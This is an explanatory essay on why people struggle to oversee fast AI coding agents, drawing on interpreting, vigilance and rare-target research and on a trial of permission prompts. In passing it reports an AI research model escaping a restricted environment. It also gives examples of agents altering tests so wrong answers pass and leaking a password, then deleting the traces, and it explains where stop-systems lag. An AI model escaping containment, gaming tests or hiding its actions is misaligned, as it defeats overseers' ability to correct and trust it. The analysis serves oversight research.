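Using this evidence takes more effort than listening to a speaker. Interpreters hear the speaker even while reading the caption, so what they hear can contradict the caption as they read it. A developer has to stop reading the agent's commentary, open the file and find the changed line, and the agent may have moved on to another file before the developer finishes comparing the two.

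## How speed limits what a person can check

A developer falls behind a fast agent much as an interpreter falls behind a fast speaker. Experiments on interpreters show roughly how much accuracy drops as speech gets faster, and simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how many of an agent's actions one person can check.

### What a fast speaker costs an interpreter

In his 2016 dissertation, Paweł Korpal compared interpreters at a slow and a fast speaking rate. According to figures from Desmet and colleagues, professionals got wrong or left out nearly 30% of numbers at the slow rate and 43% at the fast one. For students, the share rose from 44% to 56%. The increase was about the same for both groups, and professionals with a fast speaker did hardly better than students with a slow one. Korpal and Stachowiak-Szymczak, who tested 30 professionals and 24 trainees, also found that fast delivery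 reduced accuracy on numbers. Their professionals were more accurate at both speeds, so experience helps but does not remove the effect of speed.

Live aids may help most when the speaker is fast. In one experiment, twelve postgraduate students each interpreted four English talks into Chinese, two at 113 words a minute and two at 157, with live captions for one talk at each speed. A professional interpreter marked their accuracy and completeness. At the slow speed, the students averaged 76 points without captions and 74 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. At the fast speed, captions raised the average by eight points. The fast talks were also in slightly harder English, so pace may not be the only reason captions helped more there.

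The students looked at the captions for just over two minutes per talk at both speeds, so they evidently did not save them for the fast talks, where they helped. In the slow talks, reading the captions had no measurable benefit. Several students said they could not hear properly while concentrating on the text.

### How late an aid can be

Staying close behind the speaker is a common way to cope with numbers, since there is less to remember, but interpreters may not do it much in practice. *Ear–voice span in simultaneous interpreting* (2025) analysed European Parliament speeches interpreted between Polish and English, and found no shorter delay for numbers or names. A slow aid rules out staying close, because an interpreter who needs to see the number on the screen must lag behind the speaker by at least the aid's delay.

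Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, tested how long a delay interpreters can cope with when a screen shows them the numbers in a speech. They expected interpreters to cope with delays within the average ear-voice span, which they put at two to three seconds. Eight students interpreted a seven-minute English speech into Italian. The researchers had replaced each of its 25 numbers with a beep, so the students could get the numbers only from the screen. The numbers appeared one second after the beep in the first part of the speech, and the delay rose by one second in each later part, up to five seconds.

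The students' accuracy on numbers was 97% or higher with delays of up to three seconds, 93% at four seconds and 95% at five. Their accuracy in naming what a number referred to fell further, from 100% at three seconds to 86% at five. At four seconds they stumbled on a quarter of the numbers they spoke, compared with 6% or fewer at shorter delays. Three evaluators also rated the delivery of whole passages as much less fluent from four seconds onwards.

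Fantinuoli and Montecchio conclude that a two-second delay does no harm and that a three-second delay causes no major disruption. Desmet and colleagues attribute to Robin Setton an older observation that errors with numbers typically occur when the ear-voice span exceeds three or four seconds, which suggests a similar limit.

The experiment gives only a rough figure. The longest delays always came last, so tiredness or a harder passage could explain some of the decline, and practice may have improved the results at three seconds. Each delay was tested with only five numbers, so a couple of slips could shift a percentage noticeably. The speaker was also slow, at about 105 words a minute. A three-second delay covers about five words at that pace, but nearly eight at 157 words a minute, the speed of the fast talks in the caption experiment. If the limit depends on how many words a person can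 hold in memory, the longest tolerable delay will be shorter for a fast speaker.

A developer watching an agent has less to remember, because the agent's earlier commands stay on the screen. If a warning arrives three seconds late, the developer can still read it beside the command it concerns, but by then the command may have finished and others will have followed it.

### How many actions one person can check

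Suppose an agent takes *r* actions a second and a person needs *s* seconds to judge each one. The person can judge 1/*s* actions a second, so the largest share they can check is

1 ÷ (*r* × *s*)

or all of them, if *r* × *s* is no more than 1. With one action every two seconds and eight seconds per judgement, *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 8, so the person can check at most a quarter of the actions.

A person who has time to check only a quarter of an agent's actions can choose which quarter in different ways. One who checks everything in order builds up a queue. After ten minutes the agent has taken 300 actions and the person has judged 75, leaving 225 that need another half an hour. The person falls 45 seconds further behind with every minute that passes. If harm becomes irreversible one minute after an action, then from about the tenth action, less than a minute and a half into the run, the person's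 judgements come too late to prevent it, even if they are correct.

A person who skips ahead to the latest action stays up to date but never sees three quarters of the run. That may be enough to catch a recurring fault. If an agent makes the same mistake five times at scattered points, someone who sees a random quarter of its actions has a 76% chance of seeing at least one instance. They have only a 25% chance of seeing a fatal command that occurs once.

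Both figures in this example are assumptions, and agents differ widely in pace. Reading a file takes a moment, while running a large set of tests can take many minutes. The table shows how the limit changes with the agent's pace if each judgement still takes eight seconds.

| Time between actions | Largest share one person can check | Time needed to check a ten-minute run in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 25% | 40 minutes |
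| 4 seconds | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 8 seconds | 100% | 10 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

In the third row, the person keeps up only by working without a break and never spending more than eight seconds on a judgement. The time real judgements take varies much more than that. If 19 actions out of 20 take two seconds to judge and the other takes two minutes, the average is still about eight seconds. But while the person spends those two minutes on the action that most deserves study, an agent that acts every two seconds takes 60 more actions, which the person misses.

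When actions come in bursts, a person can fall behind even if they can keep up with the average rate. If ten actions arrive in 20 seconds and 80 quiet seconds follow, the average is one action every ten seconds. A person who needs eight seconds per judgement still finishes judging the last action about a minute after it appeared. Interpreters' load peaks in a similar way.

People under time pressure usually read faster instead of letting a queue build up. With two seconds for each action, a person could look at all of them. If careful study reveals 90% of faults, studying a quarter of the actions catches 22.5% of all faults, so skimming every action catches more only if a two-second look reveals more than 22.5% of them. Two seconds may be plenty to recognise a command that deletes a customer database, but probably far too little to work out that an agent has changed a test so that a wrong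 answer passes.

The person can also combine the two. If they glance at every action for one second and study one in eight for eight seconds more, they can still keep pace with the agent. This works only if they can tell from a glance which action to study.

A live aid that halved the time per judgement would double the share a person could check, from a quarter to a half. It might do that by highlighting the changed line or showing the instruction the action is meant to carry out. An aid that takes more time to read than it saves would reduce the share. The slow talks in the caption experiment illustrate this risk, since the students spent two minutes reading for no visible benefit.

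### Several agents at once

Many developers now run more than one agent. Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem and call the number of robots that one person can control at once the fan-out. They estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before it can work alone again. In the simplest version,

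fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

If agents work for 40 seconds and then wait for a decision that takes the person eight seconds, the fan-out is 1 + 40 ÷ 8, or six agents. The person spends eight seconds on each and gets back to the first just as it needs another decision.

A fan-out of six is optimistic, because someone who returns to an agent has to remember what it was doing. If that takes 12 seconds, the interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to three. Two agents will also sometimes need a decision at the same time, so one has to wait, which wastes time but does no damage.

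Supervising several agents at once is much harder when they don't stop for approval. If an agent acts every two seconds and a person needs eight seconds to judge each action, the person can check a quarter of that agent's actions. With four such agents, they can check about 6% of the actions. While they look at one agent, faults in the other three go unnoticed and may become irreversible.

Neglect time is also harder to estimate for an AI agent than for a robot driving across a field. An operator can see that the robot has stopped or is heading for a ditch. But an agent that alters a test in its first ten seconds may go on producing tidy work for an hour, so it appears to need no attention even though it needed some almost immediately.

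### The time left to intervene

Checking an action in time to stop the harm requires a series of steps to fit inside the intervention window:

waiting + noticing + judging + deciding + halting ≤ intervention window

Waiting is the time before the person gets to the action, and halting is the time between their order and the agent stopping. A developer might be busy with the previous action for four seconds, then take two seconds to notice the new one, eight to judge it, and three to decide and press a key. If the agent stops immediately, the total is 17 seconds, enough for eight more actions at one every two seconds.

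Large systems may not stop immediately. OpenAI has built a central system that tracks jobs using its research models and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company gave the same figure in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

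In 35 seconds, an agent that acts every two seconds can take 17 actions, one that acts every five seconds can take seven, and one that acts every 30 seconds can take one. If the imaginary developer's order took 35 seconds to work, the total time would rise from 17 seconds to 52, and the number of further actions from eight to 26.

The delay is at most 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the system checks whether a job still has permission to run each time the job requests more output from the model. The delay occurs because the permissions sit in a cache, a temporary store that takes time to update, so a job may keep its permission for a while after someone has cancelled it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all such requests until Control Room is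 working again.

Blocking the model's next output does not undo a command the model has already sent. If that command started a long deletion on another computer, the deletion could continue after the output is blocked. To stop the harm, an overseer may also need to cut off the agent's access to that computer.

The halt itself often takes up only a small part of the total response time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a way out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept running until someone ended the job by hand, roughly two and a half hours later.

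TechSpot doesn't report how often the model acted. An agent acting once every two seconds could take about 450 actions in the 15 minutes before the alert, 90 more before the acknowledgement and 4,500 before the manual stop. Compared with those delays, 35 seconds hardly matters. The person reacted fairly quickly. Most of the time passed after someone knew about the problem, and neither a more attentive overseer nor a better display would have fixed that.

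OpenAI had set slower targets a month earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, an agent could act for an hour before being paused, taking 1,800 actions at the same assumed pace. That delay could be acceptable for a model in a sealed environment, where few of its actions have lasting effects, but it would be too slow to stop an agent about to delete a live database.

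By November OpenAI no longer relied on staff for the most urgent decision, whether to pause the work. EconoTimes reports that if a research model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically and alerts security staff. They can then take their time investigating because the model isn't running.

### Ways around the limit

Pausing before every action lets the person check them all, but it slows the run. If an agent needs two seconds to produce an action and then waits eight for approval, a run that would take ten minutes without pauses takes 50. Pausing only before serious actions adds much less time. If one action in 50 requires approval, the same run has six pauses and takes 48 seconds longer, an increase of 8%. Someone still has to decide in advance which actions are serious, and any fault in the other 294 actions gets through unchecked.

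The default when a person doesn't answer also matters. A permission prompt keeps the agent waiting, and OpenAI's August rule similarly made staff pause a run if they could not clear it in time, so in both cases a slow decision delays the work. With a stop button, the agent instead keeps going until somebody presses it.

A system can also delay an action's effects without stopping the agent. An email program that holds outgoing messages for a minute gives the sender a chance to cancel them, and a system could hold an agent's messages or payments in the same way. This helps with a burst of actions, since the person can catch up afterwards, but not if the agent always acts faster than the person can check. In the example where the agent acts every two seconds and each judgement takes eight, the person is a minute behind after checking about ten actions. A longer hold only delays the point at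 which actions start to take effect before the person has checked them.

Batching, or reviewing several actions together, can reduce the review time per action. For example, a person can check thirty edits to one file by comparing its old and new versions once. If an agent takes 50 actions in 100 seconds and the person can check their combined result in one minute, the person can keep up. But a fault at the start of the batch goes unexamined until the 100 seconds are over, and the person may need another minute to find it. A batch review can also miss actions that leave no trace in the result. If an agent sent a password to an outside website and then deleted the file it had used, comparing the remaining files would not reveal the leak.

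When an action can be reversed, a person can check it later, but they still have to check it. Claude Code, for instance, saves copies of the files it edits, so a developer can take as long as they like to find an altered test. But an agent that acts every two seconds takes 14,400 actions in eight hours, and checking each one for eight seconds would take 32 hours. The agent will also have built on its mistake in the meantime. If the developer finds the altered test after ten minutes, they can restore it in a moment, but they may also have to examine or discard up to 300 later actions.

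## Why attention fails when faults are rare

Even when an agent acts slowly enough for one person to check every action, that person may miss the one that matters. Most of an agent's actions are fine, so its overseer rarely sees anything wrong. People get worse at detecting faults the longer they watch, and they miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

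In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 in half an hour, so roughly one step in 100 to 150 was a skip.

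In one experiment, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes.

Mackworth also tried several ways of changing the result:

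- A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely.
- Some participants had to listen for a telephone while they watched. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when a call came after an hour, urging them to try harder.
- Others had a second display showing an aircraft entering a danger zone, and Mackworth told them to expect more signals there. This made no difference.

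The call probably helped because it interrupted the watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University, notes that Mackworth could reduce the decline with interruptions or feedback on performance, but not by urging people to pay extra attention. Telling a developer to concentrate harder on an agent's output is therefore unlikely to help much.

### How large the decline is in real work

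Some researchers doubt that the decline is as large or as general as is often assumed. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 experiments and called the decline "more presumed than established". With stationary signals, such as a light that grew brighter, the decline was small and stopped by about 35 minutes. It was larger with moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. He also complained that few experimenters had properly measured how well people detected the signals before the watch began, which makes it hard to say how much their detection declined.

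In 2013, the psychologist Peter Hancock argued that experimenters partly create the effect by imposing dull tasks that people would never choose to do.

Real work is also more varied than watching a pointer. In experiments that the National Academies describe, Jack Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between six and 36 sources at once for several hours. They found little or no decline, but participants missed signals throughout. Harry Jerison used three displays and found a decline that began with the first signal. Complexity can evidently help or hurt, and nobody has fully explained when it does one or the other.

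Practice may solve part of the problem. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise certain signals automatically. Their detection of those signals then stayed steady, and declined only for signals that took deliberate effort. A developer might learn to automatically recognise a command that deletes a database. But working out that an agent has changed a test to accept a wrong answer will always take effort, so a developer's ability to detect this is likely to decline.

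### Overloaded or bored

The two main explanations for the decline imply opposite remedies. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than a person can restore it. Underload theories hold that watching is so undemanding that people start to respond mindlessly and think about something else. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains that overload theories predict a steeper decline when the task becomes more demanding, while underload theories predict a steeper decline when it becomes less demanding.

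Experiments support both the overload and boredom theories. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to hold locations in memory, as overload theories predict. In Mackworth's work, recovery after a half-hour break fits either theory, but the effect of a telephone call is easier to explain if the participants had been bored, because a call gives little rest. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, which also fits either theory.

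Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as an open question. Both explanations could be right at different moments. A developer may be overloaded while an agent edits ten files in a burst and bored during the 20 minutes of test runs that follow.

### Failing to see a fault and failing to report it

A person who lets a fault pass may not have noticed anything odd, or may have noticed something and decided it was probably harmless. Signal detection theory distinguishes these cases. Suppose a developer judges each of an agent's edits by how suspicious it looks. Faulty edits look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but some faulty edits look tidy and some correct ones look strange.

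Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely each group spreads. The response criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the developer speaks up, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A higher c means more reluctance to report a fault. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of faults reported) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of sound edits reported as faults):

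d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle.

The table shows an imaginary developer who starts with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, and three ways they could come to catch fewer faults.

| What changes | Faults reported | Sound edits reported as faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% |
| The criterion rises from 0 to 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
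| Sensitivity falls from 2 to 1 | 69% | 31% |
| The developer stops attending 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

A company that counts only the faults it catches would see the same drop in all three cases, though the remedies differ. A clearer display might restore sensitivity, but it would do little to help someone who sees the problem and hesitates to stop the run.

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people became more cautious about reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. According to the National Academies, caution often explains the decline, and sensitivity falls mainly when signals are faint, events come quickly or the task relies on memory. Someone watching a fast agent faces at least the last two conditions.

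The Dalhousie review casts doubt even on this. People in these experiments raise so few false alarms that estimates of sensitivity are unreliable, and lapses of attention can look like a loss of sensitivity. In the last row of the table, for example, putting 69% and 13% into the formulas suggests that d′ fell to about 1.6 and c rose to 0.3, although neither changed while the developer was paying attention.

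Becoming more reluctant to speak up is reasonable when faults are rare. If one edit in 1,000 is faulty and the developer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, they should question an edit only if what they see is at least 999 times as likely to come from a faulty edit as from a sound one. With a d′ of 2, they would then catch fewer than 1% of the faults. If they consider a missed fault 100 times worse than a false alarm, they should lower their criterion, which would let them catch 44% of the faults while wrongly questioning 1.6% of sound edits. The number of faults a person catches therefore depends partly on how bad they think a miss would be, and not only on how well they can tell faulty edits from sound ones.

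### Searching for things that are hardly ever there

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed in 2005 that people often miss rare items even when they can look for as long as they like. In such experiments, a person searches a picture for a target, such as a weapon in a simulated X-ray of luggage, and says whether it is there. People typically miss about 10% of targets when half of the pictures contain one, but 30% to 40% when targets are rare.

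*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target shifted towards "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies found smaller shifts, which suggests that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over beginners.

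Wolfe's group also found that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Some misses are hasty keypresses, which people can correct if they get the chance.

The criterion adapts quickly. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and Michael Van Wert gradually changed how common targets were over 1,000 pictures. People seemed to base their criterion on the last two or three dozen pictures. If developers adapt as fast, 30 actions without a fault would be enough to make them more reluctant to object. An agent that acts every two seconds completes that many in a minute.

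Feedback after every picture makes the shift larger, probably because it keeps confirming that "nothing there" was right. A developer who approves one action after another and sees no harm may likewise come to expect none. Occasional reports on performance differ from constant reassurance, so this is consistent with Mackworth's finding that feedback helps people stay attentive. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, also found that periodic feedback can lessen the decline in attention, though how much depends on the person's cognitive ability.

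Wolfe and colleagues had some success with short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which made people more willing to report targets afterwards. Planting test faults in an agent's work applies the same idea. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes an experiment that kept the total number of targets constant and varied the mix, and people still missed more of whichever kind was rarer. Finding many planted typing errors may therefore not prepare a developer to notice that the agent has altered a test.

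People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together, so that half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

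Radiologists can study an image until they decide, whereas the signals in most vigilance experiments vanish at once. A person overseeing an agent deals with both situations, since commands scroll past but edited files remain available. The hospital study suggests that having time to look will not by itself stop people from missing rare faults in those files.

### Minds that wander

Boredom may account for much of the rare-target effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

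People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. Target rarity added little to predictions of accuracy that already accounted for mind wandering. Every display in a search task requires an answer, so someone whose mind has wandered may well press "absent" by default, which would look like a cautious criterion for reporting targets.

Dewis and colleagues still believe that rarity has some direct effect, since the evidence against it was not decisive and two decades of research point to it. When targets were rare, participants reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target, but there was no clear difference on displays without one. Participants could not have known in advance which kind of display was coming, so their answers may partly reflect how the search had gone. The frequent questions also reminded participants to concentrate,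 and the researchers think their minds would have wandered more without the reminders.

### Why most warnings are false

A warning system could help because it doesn't get bored, but when faults are rare, even a good one produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them faulty, and the system flags about 90% of the faulty actions and about 5% of the sound ones. It would raise about nine correct alarms and 500 false ones.

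| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound actions | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Only nine of the 509 warnings are real, or one in 57. A developer who spends eight seconds on each will take 68 minutes to find nine faults, and will often dismiss 50 or more warnings in a row before reaching a real one. Most people would soon stop reading the warnings carefully. If the developer opens only one warning in ten, chosen at random, they will see about one of the nine real faults.

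Network security analysts already do work in which real faults are rare. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, they investigate large numbers of alerts individually, and most turn out to be false.

The system still helps a great deal, because faults are about 18 times as common among the warnings as among all actions. But only 1.8% of the warnings are for real faults. Most of the low-prevalence experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and people missed many of them. The developer therefore has fewer actions to check, but the faults among them are still rare enough to be easy to miss.

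For half of the warnings to be real, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of sound actions, less than a fiftieth of the rate in the example. Its designers can reduce false alarms by raising the system's criterion for issuing a warning, but it will then miss more faults.

Developers can also come to trust the absence of a warning too much. Only one of the 9,491 actions without a warning is faulty, so someone who checks them will almost never find a fault and will reasonably stop. The same developer can end up trusting the warnings too little, and both habits come from experience with the system.

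### Out of the loop

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating a job leaves its operator least prepared for emergencies, which she called an irony of automation. Her argument rests partly on Mackworth's work, which she cited as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but someone then has to watch for failures of the alarm, where even less happens.

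In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or changed over time. Among people who also had other tasks to do, those monitoring the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those monitoring the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

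When a system performs steadily, people who are busy with other tasks seem to watch it less. People who did nothing but monitor performed well. Their results don't fit easily with Mackworth's, but they suggest that a developer who only watches the agent may do much better, at least for a limited time, than one who watches it while doing other work.

Looking at the screen may not be enough to prepare a person to take over when automation fails. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. The researchers varied how much of the work the system did. When it failed, people who had left more of the work to it took longer to decide. They also had poorer situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely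 reason was that these people had moved from working on the problem to passively taking in information about it.

Mitchell and colleagues see the same out-of-the-loop problem in people who use coding agents and become "cognitively distant" from code they must review. A developer who writes a function knows why each line is there, but one who watched an agent write it may have read every line and still not know which ones matter. They will need time to work that out when something breaks.

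### What half an hour does to interpreters

Simultaneous interpreters never have the chance to become passive, but their work still deteriorates. They usually take turns of about 30 minutes. In a 1998 pilot study, Barbara Moser-Mercer, Alexander Künzli and Marina Korac had interpreters continue past that point and measured their stress and the quality of their translations. After roughly half an hour, quality began to decline and errors of meaning increased, but the interpreters were largely unaware of the decline. The researchers attributed it to psychological and physiological strain. A pilot study cannot establish the exact limit, but this one suggests that people should not rely on feeling tired to know when to stop.

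Interpreters who work remotely tire faster. *Remote interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, 2003) reports a controlled experiment in which the quality of their work declined sooner than that of interpreters in the same place as the speakers. People who oversee agents also see the agents' work only through a screen, but it is unknown whether this tires them in the same way.

The half-hour declines seen in interpreters and in Mackworth's study probably have different causes. Overload, rather than boredom, explains the interpreters' decline well. Their task rarely lets up, and an interpreter whose mind wanders for five seconds has nothing to say and notices at once.

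Active work may protect attention because, unlike watching, it forces people to process and respond to each part of the material. Interpreters, for example, cannot translate a sentence without making some sense of it, and they hear the result in their own voice.

Giving a watcher something else to do is not enough, though. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, the extra tasks competed with monitoring, and people missed more failures. An interpreter's speaking also competes with listening, but it keeps the interpreter's mind on the speech because it depends on the same content. For a developer, the nearest equivalent might be predicting what the agent should change before looking at the edit, much like the preliminary decision Green describes. This would slow the work, but it would keep the developer's mind on the code.

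## What people catch when they approve an AI agent's actions

Research on rare targets suggests that a developer who approves one harmless command after another will probably miss the harmful one. Anthropic published a large, direct test of this in August 2026, and the test is central to its case for using an automated check to evaluate individual actions.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

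Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows from that:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, six more than the check alone. Another 110 would still have run.

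The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%. They blocked 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes were unrelated to the check's. If every command was different, chance would produce such a large shortfall less than once in a hundred trials. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two well-disguised ones could explain the gap. Either way, the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

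The testers' low catch rate matters more than this overlap. Even if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have added only 16 catches. Someone who caught half of the dangerous commands, independently of the check, would have added 58.

The total of 943 also assumes that either the check or the tester can stop a command. But when the check blocks a command, Claude sometimes asks the user to approve it anyway. If the testers had made the final decision on every command the check blocked, and had judged as they did in the trial, only 137 would have stayed blocked. People may well examine a rare prompt that follows a block more carefully than the fiftieth routine one, but the trial did not test that.

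Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, a decline in people's attention to permission prompts after they have answered many. Some of the fall could also be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the group that reached 50.

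Fatigue also explains less of the overall result than the drop suggests. If all 1,053 testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have blocked about 180 commands instead of 143, and five out of six would still have approved.

### Whether real developers would do better

The testers didn't own the files and faced no consequences for a wrong approval. Someone who knows that an environment is disposable might read a command that wipes it, understand it and approve it anyway. A developer responsible for a live customer database would probably check more carefully.

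Other features of the trial should have helped the testers. People who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In ordinary work, a harmful command may look routine, and a developer may answer prompts for weeks without seeing one.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It reports how many dangerous commands the check blocked in the trial, but not how many safe ones it would have blocked. By that measure, a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions. That suggests the check doesn't interrupt constantly, but it doesn't show whether the blocks were justified. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than asking people to approve action after action, but points out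 that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The trial therefore gives good reason to think that people who approve prompts in long sessions miss most of the dangerous ones. But the 13.6% catch rate comes from testers working on somebody else's project, and a careful developer with something to protect could catch a much larger share.

### Approvals and harm in real sessions

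Anthropic's usage data comes from real work, where people have something to lose, but it is harder to interpret. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which could reflect either careful reading or reflexive clicking. If only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only that one would approve 99.9%. Users also rejected 39% of plans, but this shows only that they are willing to refuse.

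Users' settings are more informative because they show that many people have chosen to stop looking at some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% had at some point either turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to operate a computer. The share who had written their own rules to allow such commands was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

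Anthropic also tried to compare the harm that agents did with and without manual approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, taken only from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

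At that severity or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated check. The difference held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These are shares of the flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag sessions in one mode more often than in the other. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones involve serious harm, even though the two modes are equally safe.

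Users also choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because they work on systems where mistakes are serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. About half of users have rules that let some commands through without a prompt, so some of the harmful actions in the "manual" sessions may have run without anyone seeing them. The comparison is at best evidence about manual mode as people use it in practice. It can't show how many faults they catch when they read a prompt.

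### A higher catch rate in a shorter test

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

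One group had to approve or refuse each action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and approved 94% of the required actions, spending just under eight seconds on each decision.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, so nobody had time to get used to seeing only harmless ones. The session had 18 prompts instead of 50 or more, and each prompt described the action in everyday language. Low stakes are a less likely explanation, because Yan's participants had no real money or messages at risk either.

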